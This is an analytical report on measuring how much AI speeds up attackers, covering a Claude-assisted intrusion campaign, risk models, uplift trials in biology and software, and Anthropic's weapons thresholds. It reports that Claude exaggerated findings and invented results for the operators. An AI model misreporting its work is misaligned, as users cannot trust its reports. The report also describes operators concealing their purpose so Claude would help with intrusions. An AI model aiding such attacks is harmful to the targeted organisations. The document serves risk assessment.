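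Even if the estimate is right, it measures how much of the work AI did, not how much time it saved. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the same intrusions would have taken without AI. If AI did 85% of the work at the speed of a human team, each intrusion would have taken as long as before, but each operator could have handled about six or seven at once. If AI did its 85% instantly, each intrusion would have been at most 6.7 times faster. The list of 30 targets suggests the group used at least some of the benefit to attack more organisations at once, which raises the number of attempts in the model of uplift described earlier.

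Checking Claude's work also lengthened the effort, because the operators had to verify its claims before they could rely on them. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public.

GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally organised, and it relied mostly on standard tools that anyone can download. It could probably have broken into some of the same organisations without AI, so AI mainly saved it time and labour. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to attack on a similar scale. Unlike this campaign, that would be an example of newly enabled success.

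The campaign's speed also had a drawback, because it increased the risk of discovery that came with using a company's AI service. At its peak, the group was sending several requests a second, a pace no human team could match. The operators hid their purpose from Claude for long enough to launch the attacks, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, closing accounts and warning victims. Before it was discovered, the group had stolen data from some victims and had apparently passed its access to other teams. An attacker who runs a model on his own computers avoids the risk of being discovered by an AI company, though he may have to use a weaker model.

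## Whether speed matters when success was certain anyway

Some attackers may face almost no risk of being stopped. Suppose the team in the opening example, which needs six years, never gives up, meets no interference, and is certain to succeed eventually. If AI shortens its work to eighteen months, a sceptic can argue that AI has only made the same attack happen sooner.

The sceptic is right that AI doesn't raise the chance of success here. But to conclude that AI adds no harm, he also has to assume that the date of the attack doesn't matter, that the team attacks no more often than it otherwise would, and that the world is no better defended after six years than after eighteen months.

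### The cost of an earlier attack

Suppose the attack kills a thousand people who would each have lived another 40 years if there were no attack. If, without AI, the same people would have died in the attack four and a half years later, they lose 4,500 years of life in total. If the attack would never have happened without AI, they lose 40,000 years. By this measure, harm brought forward is about 11% as bad as new harm. Bringing the attack forward is as bad as causing about 112 new deaths, or as giving a group that couldn't otherwise carry it out an 11% chance of doing so.

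The percentage is the time saved divided by the years the victims had left. If this attack happened three weeks sooner, its victims would lose about 58 years of life in total, equivalent to one or two additional deaths. If an attack that kills a million people happened a year sooner, the loss would be equivalent to 25,000 additional deaths.

The victims may be different people, however. An attack after eighteen months may kill a thousand people whom the later attack would have missed, and spare the thousand whom the later attack would have killed. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the loss is 40,000 years of life either way. The total across the whole population is therefore no higher with the earlier attack, although the people who die because of the earlier date each lose 40 years.

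The effect of speed is easier to judge when the damage is lasting. If an attack permanently leaves a country $10 billion a year poorer, carrying it out four and a half years earlier adds $45 billion in losses. Causing a week-long blackout earlier does not make it last longer.

Economists also tend to give later losses less weight, by discounting them at some rate r a year. If an attack comes Δ years sooner, the added cost, as a share of the cost of new damage on the earlier date, is

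1 − e^(−rΔ)

Delaying a harm by four and a half years reduces its present value by 4% at a discount rate of 1% and by 13% at 3%. The delay makes no difference at a rate of zero, which many philosophers think is the right rate for lives.

A state may also want a weapon mainly to threaten its neighbours, in which case it is certain to get the weapon but not to use it. If there is a 2% chance of use in each year that the state has the weapon, getting it four and a half years early creates a nearly 9% chance that the state uses it during those extra years.

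### More attacks in the same time

If AI shortens an attack from six years to one, an attacker who starts again as soon as he finishes can complete twelve attacks in twelve years instead of two. Every attack succeeds either way, but ten of the twelve would not have happened in that period without AI, so most of the harm is new.

The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* can represent the effect of speed even when success was already certain, because they include the number of attempts separately from the chance that each one succeeds. The paper defines *efficacy uplift* as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, and *volume uplift* as the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it.

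| | Six-year efforts | One-year efforts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 1/6 | 1 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Damage per success | D | D | 1 |
| Expected damage per year | D/6 | D | 6 |

Efficacy uplift is 1, the same as for an AI system that does nothing, while volume uplift is 6. Speed raises efficacy uplift only if it makes each attempt more likely to succeed, for example by letting the attacker finish before anyone can stop him. Speed can also increase the number of attackers, because quicker attacks draw in newcomers.

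For a patient attacker, much of the time saved may come from preparation. Some of the models treat studying the target and acquiring tools as certain to succeed, since an attack cannot begin without them. An attacker who fails at this stage makes fewer attempts. Better preparation can improve the attacker's chances at later steps, but if AI only makes preparation faster, efficacy uplift stays the same. The models also estimate damage per year, so they have no obvious way to represent a change in the date of a single attack.

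In the paper's estimates, the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor to the change in risk. Language models generated most of these estimates, with the rationale that more attacks would raise the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. Human experts considered one scenario, about a ransomware gang. They expected AI to save the gang a lot of time on finding flaws and writing exploits, but some doubted that the gang would want to risk many more attacks. An attacker whom nobody can stop has no such reason to hold back, so the estimates may understate how much that attacker would gain from speed.

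AI can also let an attacker hit many targets at once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report about a campaign against flaws in PaperCut, which is printer management software. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

An attacker may gain less than a factor of six from AI. If he has to wait two years after each attack for another opportunity, AI shortens his cycle from eight years to three, so he attacks 2.7 times as often. If each attack does 20% less damage than the one before because people learn from each attack, twelve attacks do 2.6 times as much damage as two. A state that wants a single arsenal may have no reason to repeat the effort.

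### How defences change in the meantime

People can also prepare before the first attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to reduce the harm from an AI capability already in circulation. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds. For an attack on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples include detecting intruders, repairing software flaws and giving hospitals backup power.

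An attacker who is certain to succeed will get past avoidance and defence, but remedy can still limit the impact. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish the initial harm, such as a power cut, from its eventual impact, such as deaths in hospitals. The attacker may be certain to cause the power cut, but how many people die depends partly on whether the hospitals have generators when it happens.

If better remedies reduced the damage by 10% a year, an attack after eighteen months would do 85% of the damage it would do today, and an attack after six years would do 53%. Attacking at eighteen months instead of six years would therefore add damage equal to 32% of today's level, which the later attack would not have caused.

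Vaccines are one such remedy for a biological attack. The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have vaccines and other medical countermeasures ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), from the vaccine funder CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations), shows how far vaccine developers have got toward that goal. Bundibugyo virus is a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus, and it had no approved vaccine when the World Health Organization declared an emergency over it in May 2026. A hundred days later, two candidates were in Phase 1, the first stage of trials in people. One type of vaccine reached that stage in half the time it took in the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016.

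If cases doubled every month until a vaccine arrived, a ten-month wait would lead to about a hundred times as many cases as a 100-day wait. Real outbreaks also slow down for other reasons, but an attack before developers can deliver a vaccine within 100 days could kill far more people than the same attack afterwards.

They might not reach the target. In *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) warns that it remains out of reach in many areas and that investment in countermeasures is falling. If that continues, the world could be less prepared in six years than it is now, and an early attack would then do less damage than a late one.

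### When defenders also have AI

AI can help defenders too. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI agents in which defenders repaired 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers gained initial access at a rate of 28.3%. When defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Operators of critical services find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check their quality, but attackers don't have this problem.

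The number of successful attacks can rise even when AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model each software flaw as a race between a defender who repairs it and an attacker who exploits it. AI accelerates both, and also the arrival of new flaws. If everything happens twice as fast, an attacker who wins one race in ten still wins one in ten, but there are twice as many races a year. Yun and colleagues find that successful attacks can even increase by a larger factor than the speedup.

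Cosandal and colleagues add attackers who attract other attackers to the same flaw. In their main model, the expected number of attacks on a flaw is finite only if

λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

Here λ is the rate at which each attacker attracts another, and θ is the rate at which an attacker exploits the flaw and leaves. Defenders discover a flaw at rate δ and can repair flaws at rate μ, while new flaws appear at rate γ. Attackers must therefore multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than the defenders' spare repair capacity allows.

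| | Without AI | AI doubles both sides' capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers, λ − θ | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate, δ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare repair capacity, μ − γ | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected attacks per flaw | 34 | Infinite |

The average becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open long enough to attract enormous numbers of attacks. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average stays finite.

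The result also depends on which rates AI changes. In the example, attackers join twice as fast, but they finish and leave no faster than before, and new flaws appear no faster either. If all the rates doubled, the formula would again give 34 attacks per flaw, because the same events would happen in half the time.

Defenders in this example fall behind because they find flaws too slowly. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes a different case, where AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them and finding more does not by itself make anyone safer. Defenders have a critical path too, and AI helps them little if it speeds up a step outside it.

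Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, so faster design could have saved at most a day and a half. According to CEPI, a manufacturer produced doses of one Bundibugyo vaccine within two weeks of receiving the materials, but the first volunteer did not receive one until about 12 weeks after the response began. Laboratories also lost time arranging to move samples across borders.

Steps that AI cannot shorten can change who finishes first. Suppose a defence takes five years to build and the attack takes six. If AI makes both four times faster, the defence takes fifteen months and the attack eighteen, so the defence is still ready first, but by three months instead of a year. If two of the defender's five years go on trials or legislation that AI cannot shorten, the defence takes two years and nine months, and the attack comes fifteen months before the defence is ready. The damage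 that the defence would have prevented is then new harm, even though the attack was certain to happen.

### Attackers who can afford to wait

Attackers' tools also improve, so an attack after six years may be worse than one after eighteen months. If better remedies reduce the damage by 10% a year but better tools increase it by 15%, each year of waiting makes the attack 3.5% more damaging, and the later attack would do about 17% more damage. If the team attacks as soon as it can, AI has reduced the damage from that attack by bringing it forward.

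A team that is ready after eighteen months can wait for better tools or for a moment when its target is weak, or it can attack once and then prepare another attack. Without AI, it would have had none of these options until the sixth year. It gives up little by waiting if nobody can stop it, unless its weapon deteriorates or it loses access to its target.

Defenders can also benefit from time if they get the best AI systems first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adapt. They also suggest that defenders could use such systems to repair flaws before attackers find them with weaker, widely available systems. In the example where the defence takes two years and nine months with AI, defenders would need a head start of about 20 months. The attacker would keep working at his old pace during that time and then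 finish with AI. Staged release would give defenders less of a lead over a state that could steal the system or build its own.

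## What trials with a fixed time limit can and cannot show

The examples so far have assumed that AI makes an attacker's work four or six times faster. Researchers try to measure the real figure in trials with volunteers. Most use a *fixed-time assessment*, which gives everyone the same number of hours or weeks and counts who has succeeded by the end, rather than timing people until they finish. The result is useful for judging an attacker who would give up at about the same point, but it can be badly misleading about a patient one.

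### How a time limit changes the result

Suppose a task takes people 40 weeks on average without AI and 10 weeks with it, and that both times follow the exponential distribution used earlier. In a trial that stops after eight weeks, 18% of people without AI and 55% of people with it succeed, so AI seems to triple the success rate. If the trial runs for 100 weeks instead, the rates are 92% and nearly 100%, so AI seems to make almost no difference.

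Suppose the task also includes 12 weeks of waiting for deliveries or slow experiments, which AI can't shorten. An eight-week trial would find no successes in either group, and somebody might conclude that AI is useless. The same speedup can look large, small or absent, depending on when the trial stops.

The cause is *censoring*, the loss of information about participants who had not succeeded when observation stopped but might have later. In the first eight-week trial, 82 of every 100 people without AI are still working at the end. The trial records each of them as a failure, whether they might need another day or another two years.

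Censoring also hides which kind of help AI has given. In the example, everyone would succeed eventually, so AI only saves time. Suppose instead that two-thirds of people could never do the task without AI, that the rest need 10 weeks on average, and that with AI everybody can do it at that pace. AI then newly enables success for most people without speeding anyone up. The table compares the two cases, which have the same results with AI.

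| Trial stops after | Without AI, if AI only saves time | Without AI, if AI only raises the ceiling | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 10% | 11% | 33% |
| 8 weeks | 18% | 18% | 55% |
| 26 weeks | 48% | 31% | 93% |
| 100 weeks | 92% | 33% | 100% |

An eight-week trial gives the same results whether AI saves time or enables success that people would not reach without it. Checking progress at four weeks hardly helps, because in a group of 75 people the difference between 10% and 11% is about one person. Only a longer trial that keeps following the people without AI can distinguish the two cases.

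A fixed-time trial measures the height of two time-cost curves at one moment. That may be the right moment for an impulsive attacker. Righetti estimated that about two-thirds of novices who put in a month would stop before three months, so an eight-week trial covers much of the time such people would spend. The same trial covers about 3% of a six-year project.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices, which took place near Boston between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Each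 participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, with no instruction except on safety and how to use chatbots, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff judged the samples without knowing who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

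That is weak evidence that AI does not help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

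After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and they argue that this probably rules out larger effects. But the estimate applies to what novices can do within eight weeks, and the same speedup could produce a different ratio in a longer trial, as the invented example showed.

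Participants had less than eight weeks for virus production because they first had to succeed at cell culture. By day 45, only about half of the internet group had done so, which left the others at most eight days for virus production. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by day 31. About 18% of the AI group succeeded at virus production, compared with 12% of the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.192). If it is real, AI may have helped with virus production directly, or it may only have let people start two weeks sooner. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects.

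### Measuring time when most people do not finish

Researchers cannot calculate an average completion time when many people never finish, and leaving those people out would make a slow group look fast. One solution is the *restricted mean survival time*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. In a trial of a task, "survival" means not having succeeded yet, and anyone who has not succeeded by the end is counted as taking the full length of the trial. If three people have 53 days, and one succeeds on day 10, another on day 30 and the third not at all, the restricted mean is (10 + 30 + 53)/3 = 31 days.

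For a trial of length L, the measure is the area under the curve that shows what share of people have yet to succeed:

RMST(L) = ∫ [1 − p(t)] dt, from 0 to L

where p(t) is the share who have succeeded by time t. Hong and colleagues calculated it for each task, counting from the day they made the task available.

| Task | Days available | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
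| Pipetting | 53 | 14.5 | 11.3 | −3.3 | 0.36 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 39.3 | 33.3 | −6.0 | 0.02 |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | 41.8 | 42.2 | +0.4 | 0.68 |
| Virus production | 39 | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 | 0.29 |
| RNA measurement | 23 | 22.9 | 22.1 | −0.8 | 0.18 |
| Core sequence | 53 | 51.9 | 52.0 | +0.1 | 0.88 |

The AI group was about six days faster at cell culture. Its success rate on that task was also higher, 69% compared with 55% without AI, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Using the times as well as the outcomes therefore revealed a difference that the final success rates alone had left in doubt.

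The six-day saving is an average over all participants, including the many who never succeeded, and it combines earlier successes with additional ones. It is therefore not the typical head start of somebody who succeeded with AI. The median time to success fell by more, from 45 days to 31, because the restricted mean counts slow participants as if they had finished on day 53. Both figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the saving in the restricted mean runs from one day to eleven.

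A short trial also limits how large the measured time saving can be. In the invented example, AI saves 30 weeks on average, but the difference in restricted means is only 1.7 weeks in an eight-week trial and 27 weeks in a 100-week trial. In cell culture, the six days understate the time AI saves if its advantage lasts beyond day 53, but overstate it if the slower half of the AI group would have remained stuck while the internet group caught up.

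The restricted mean is almost uninformative for the core sequence. It was about 52 of a possible 53 days in both groups because 144 of the 153 participants had not finished. We would expect these figures if AI had no effect, but also if it cut the time for this sequence from five years to one.

The cell culture result could be a fluke. The table contains six comparisons, and if they were independent and AI had no effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one had a P value below 0.05. Hong and colleagues planned the time comparisons in advance but labelled them exploratory. They did not adjust the individual task results for the number of tests because, they argued, each task reflects a different skill. A strict correction for six tests would raise the cell culture P value from 0.02 to 0.12.

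Other results point the same way. Successful participants needed a median of three attempts at cell culture with AI and four without it. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But these figures come mostly from the same people doing the same task, so they add less evidence than separate trials would.

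### Progress that stops short of success

People who fail may still get further with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. For each task, their model gave a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

The count of 21 is less impressive than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes a task has also completed all the earlier steps, so one group can lead at every step because a few more of its members started the task.

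Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the cloning task is a reason for caution. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group made at least one nearly correct product, the task's halfway milestone (29% against 24%), but a slightly smaller share finished (16% against 18%). The AI group also placed its first orders for materials sooner, but did not order the correct materials any sooner. The chatbots often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

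Somebody who orders the wrong materials in week two instead of week four might discover the mistake two weeks earlier, which would save time in a long project. Or he might trust the chatbot and order the wrong materials again. The trial ended too soon to tell how often each happened. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies or longer trials so that participants have time to finish.

### Shorter trials

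Most other uplift trials last hours or days. Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours, spread over three days, to write complete instructions for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos group's average was well above the 1.8 that Anthropic had set as a notable level. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people can shift an average noticeably.

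Counting mistakes after 16 hours doesn't measure how long a team would need to correct them. Suppose each mistake causes a failed experiment lasting two months. Using Mythos Preview instead of Opus 4.6 would then save about four and a half months. If the team could find all the mistakes by asking a colleague to read the instructions, Mythos Preview might save a week. If both sets of instructions contained a mistake the team couldn't find, both would fail however long the team worked.

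In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, and they found the results similar to those for earlier models. All ten participants had the model, so the trial cannot show what they would have managed without it. A patient team would also continue beyond two working days, showing its plan to a specialist, testing the doubtful parts and revising it.

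Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, a far larger effect than in the Boston laboratory. The tasks required no manual skill and no waiting for cells to grow, so people could do much more in 13 hours than they could in a laboratory.

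They also report that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. They might have scored higher with a day, and a patient attacker who employs experts can give them that long.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) shows that giving people more time can quickly change a trial's result. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure in bacteria, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The success rate with ChatGPT was therefore three times the rate without it after one attempt, but only a third higher after two.

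These numbers are far too small to establish either ratio. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap in its favour as large as the first one would still appear about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, and a later chemical test confirmed the product for only three of the four people with ChatGPT and two of the three without it. Still, we would expect this pattern if AI mostly saved people a failed attempt.

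If most people can complete a task without AI, a trial has little room to show any benefit. The pilot study therefore also recommends making such tasks harder with a short deadline, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. A deadline does make an effect easier to see. But if the internet group fails only because time runs out, the difference in success rates reflects time saved, and a reader may mistake it for newly enabled success.

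Two early studies of chatbots had the same difficulty. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), gave small teams seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to plan a biological attack. Experts scored the plans, and those from teams with a chatbot were not significantly better than those from teams with only the internet.

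One team said its chatbot "just saves time". The scores could not show whether this was true, because every team handed in its plan after the same seven weeks. Saving ten hours would affect a team's score only if the team used those hours to improve its plan.

Differences between teams also made any effect of AI hard to see. As Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, partway through the study RAND added a team with long experience of using chatbots, and it scored almost twice as high as comparable teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. The study also used models from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

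OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) recorded how long participants took. It tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and its main results were slight, statistically insignificant gains in the accuracy and completeness of their written answers. Even a clear difference in time would have been hard to use, because writing an answer about a laboratory procedure takes far less time than carrying it out.

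### Trials that time the work itself

When tasks are short enough for people to finish, researchers can avoid almost all censoring. METR did this with software tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI and measured how long the task took.

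The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. People can therefore misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to treat surveys and expert ratings of time saved with care.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range included zero, and newly recruited programmers took about 4% less. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some programmers would no longer take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long a single task had taken.

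The change between the two studies is also a reason for caution about old results, since a slowdown with the tools of early 2025 is weak evidence about the tools available a year later. Neither study measured a long project, which would include waiting and recruiting.

### Better ways to measure time

The easiest improvement is to publish completion times as well as success rates. Most trials already record when people submit their work, so this requires little beyond the analysis. Hong and colleagues published medians and restricted means, and the cell culture result shows why they are useful. But when nearly everybody fails, as in the core sequence, even perfect records of time provide almost no information.

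Trials could also report results at several time limits. Zhang and colleagues had participants write down their best guess at regular intervals, partly to find out when AI stops helping. This is easy when the task is to answer a question, but in a laboratory somebody has to test unfinished samples, which costs money and may disturb the work. Intermediate results can show whether AI's advantage is growing or shrinking, but not what happens after the last measurement.

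Longer trials address that directly, but they take many more hours. Participants in the Boston trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Running the same trial for a year, with as many people and sessions per week, would take up to 159,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work, plus the cost of staff and materials. Extending only the group without AI would cost less. In the earlier table, 26 weeks was enough to distinguish the two explanations, with 48% of that group succeeding under one and 31% under the other. With 75 people, that means 36 successes or 23, a fairly persuasive difference. With 25 people, it means 12 or 8, which could easily be chance.

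If the comparison group were given more time, its members would have to avoid AI for half a year, and METR's experience suggests that many people would refuse. Extending only that group's time would also not show how much the AI group could achieve with longer. A long trial may also be out of date by the time it ends. Two new models came out during the eight weeks in Boston, and six months passed between the last session and publication. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would double about five times during a two-year trial.

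Measuring progress on each step costs less than waiting for people to finish the whole task. The Los Alamos study recommends "segmented" tasks, in which people can attempt each step even if they failed the one before. If someone ruins their samples in the first week, staff give them good ones so they can continue. Researchers can then measure how much time AI saves on late steps, which few people would otherwise reach, and add up the times along the critical path.

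Staff have to prepare the materials for every step, and participants get help that a real attacker would lack. The total can also be too low, because a small error in one step may cause a failure three steps later. Hong and colleagues note that their participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one working process, obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Each of these could take a real team longer than the tasks themselves.

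Experts could estimate how much longer people who have not finished would need. In a trial like Anthropic's, graders who did not know which participants had used AI could estimate how many weeks a competent team would take to find and correct the mistakes in each set of instructions. This would take some specialist time, and it would turn a count of mistakes into a rough estimate of the time still needed.

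Experts and skilled forecasters overestimated how many people in Boston would complete the core sequence. They predicted 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Estimates of the time still needed would probably be too short as well. Researchers could check them by asking for estimates halfway through a trial and comparing them with what people had achieved by the end. However, that would test only forecasts of a few weeks, and a patient attacker may need years.

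A final improvement is to weight each success by the chance that nobody would have stopped the attacker before he reached it, using the survival formula from earlier. If n people take part and those who succeed do so at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the weighted success rate at a hazard rate h is

W = (1/n) × [e^(−ht₁) + e^(−ht₂) + …]

This weighting restores some of the difference lost in a long trial. In the 100-week trial, 92% of people succeeded without AI and nearly 100% with it. At a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, the weighted success rates are 80% and 95%. At 1 a year, as for a group that police are hunting, the weighted rates are 56% and 84%. Weighting helps little with the eight-week trial, because the formula counts people who had not yet succeeded as zero.

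The calculation takes little extra work once a trial has recorded completion times, but the hazard rate has to come from another source, and the historical rates for armed groups and states are rough. The assessor must also decide how to extrapolate from the trial task to a whole attack. If the attack would take ten times as long as the task, with the same fourfold speedup, the average completion time would be 400 weeks without AI and 100 weeks with it. At a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, AI would then raise the attacker's chance of finishing before anyone stops him from 34% to 68%. If the attack would take only as long as the task, AI would raise that chance from 84% to 95%.

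That step is hardest to justify for the attackers whose time matters most. The participants in the Boston and Los Alamos laboratories were novices, and in Anthropic's trials the biologists with doctorates worked only on documents. A state programme or a well-funded group would put skilled people in a laboratory, where AI might save them either more time or less than it saves novices.

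## How developers and governments count acceleration in their thresholds

No trial has measured how much time AI would save a skilled team on a weapons project, but developers still have to write thresholds for such teams. The difficulty shows in Anthropic's threshold for well-resourced attackers, which it has worded three different ways since March 2025. The 2025 wording explicitly counted time saved, but the current one mostly leaves it out.

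### Three wordings in fourteen months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) introduced CBRN-4, a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams. The policy's examples of such help were designing novel weapons, dramatically reducing technical barriers, and "substantially accelerating existing processes". A model could therefore reach the threshold by saving enough time, even if it helped in no other way.

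Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept these examples, but its appendix also defined the threshold without mentioning time. To meet that definition, a model would have to raise people with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. A model that made an already world-class team four times faster would match one of the examples but arguably not meet the definition, because the team's level wouldn't change.

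The same appendix set a time limit in its lower threshold, for people with only a basic scientific education, though the policy set none for state programmes. The lower threshold compared what these people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to one year. A novice who needs three years without AI and ten months with it would finish within the year only with AI, so the time he saves counts as success.

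Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the reference to acceleration. The threshold now covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Saving an expert two years would ordinarily count as significant help, so the threshold still seemed to cover acceleration.

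In April, Anthropic conceded in its card for Mythos Preview that on a "very literal reading", this model and many others already gave significant help, because they made people more productive in general. Anthropic said that this reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and that it meant a major step-change in what attackers could do, of the kind that constant access to a world-leading expert might bring. It also argued that the threshold would be meaningless if a model could reach it just by having the abilities described in the novice threshold, even though those abilities might also speed up an expert team. Anthropic left open how much the model would accelerate groups that already had expertise, and said it would probably revise the policy.

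Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May, so that it would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording is still in force in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. To meet the threshold, a model would have to enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job of design and deployment that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

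According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and a "small number" of specialists could be hundreds. The weapon's potential consequences must be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. That is a lower bar than the "far beyond" of version 3.0, so the revision widened the threshold in this respect, although it narrowed it in another.

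### What a test of substitution leaves out

The new wording still counts one kind of time, the time a team would spend looking for a specialist. An AI system that does the specialist's job meets the threshold whether it saves the team a long search or supplies a skill the team would never have found.

Time saved on work that the team's own experts can do does not count, so a system can cross the threshold even when another that helps the team more does not. Suppose two AI systems are available to the six-year team, which faces a hazard rate of 0.25 a year. The first, which would cross the threshold, replaces a specialist whom the team would have recruited after a year of searching, so the project takes five years and its chance of surviving rises from 22% to 29%. The second, which would not cross it, replaces nobody but speeds up everything the team does, so the project takes eighteen months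 and its chance rises to 69%.

Anthropic could reply that a system able to speed up everything that much would almost certainly be able to replace a specialist too. This is plausible for very large accelerations, but less clear for a system that is excellent at routine work and poor at original thinking, which is how Anthropic's testers have described its recent models.

### Acceleration in the threshold for automated research

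A separate threshold in the same Anthropic policy explicitly includes acceleration. It covers AI that can fully automate, or "otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. The policy lists weapons development, energy, robotics and AI among these fields.

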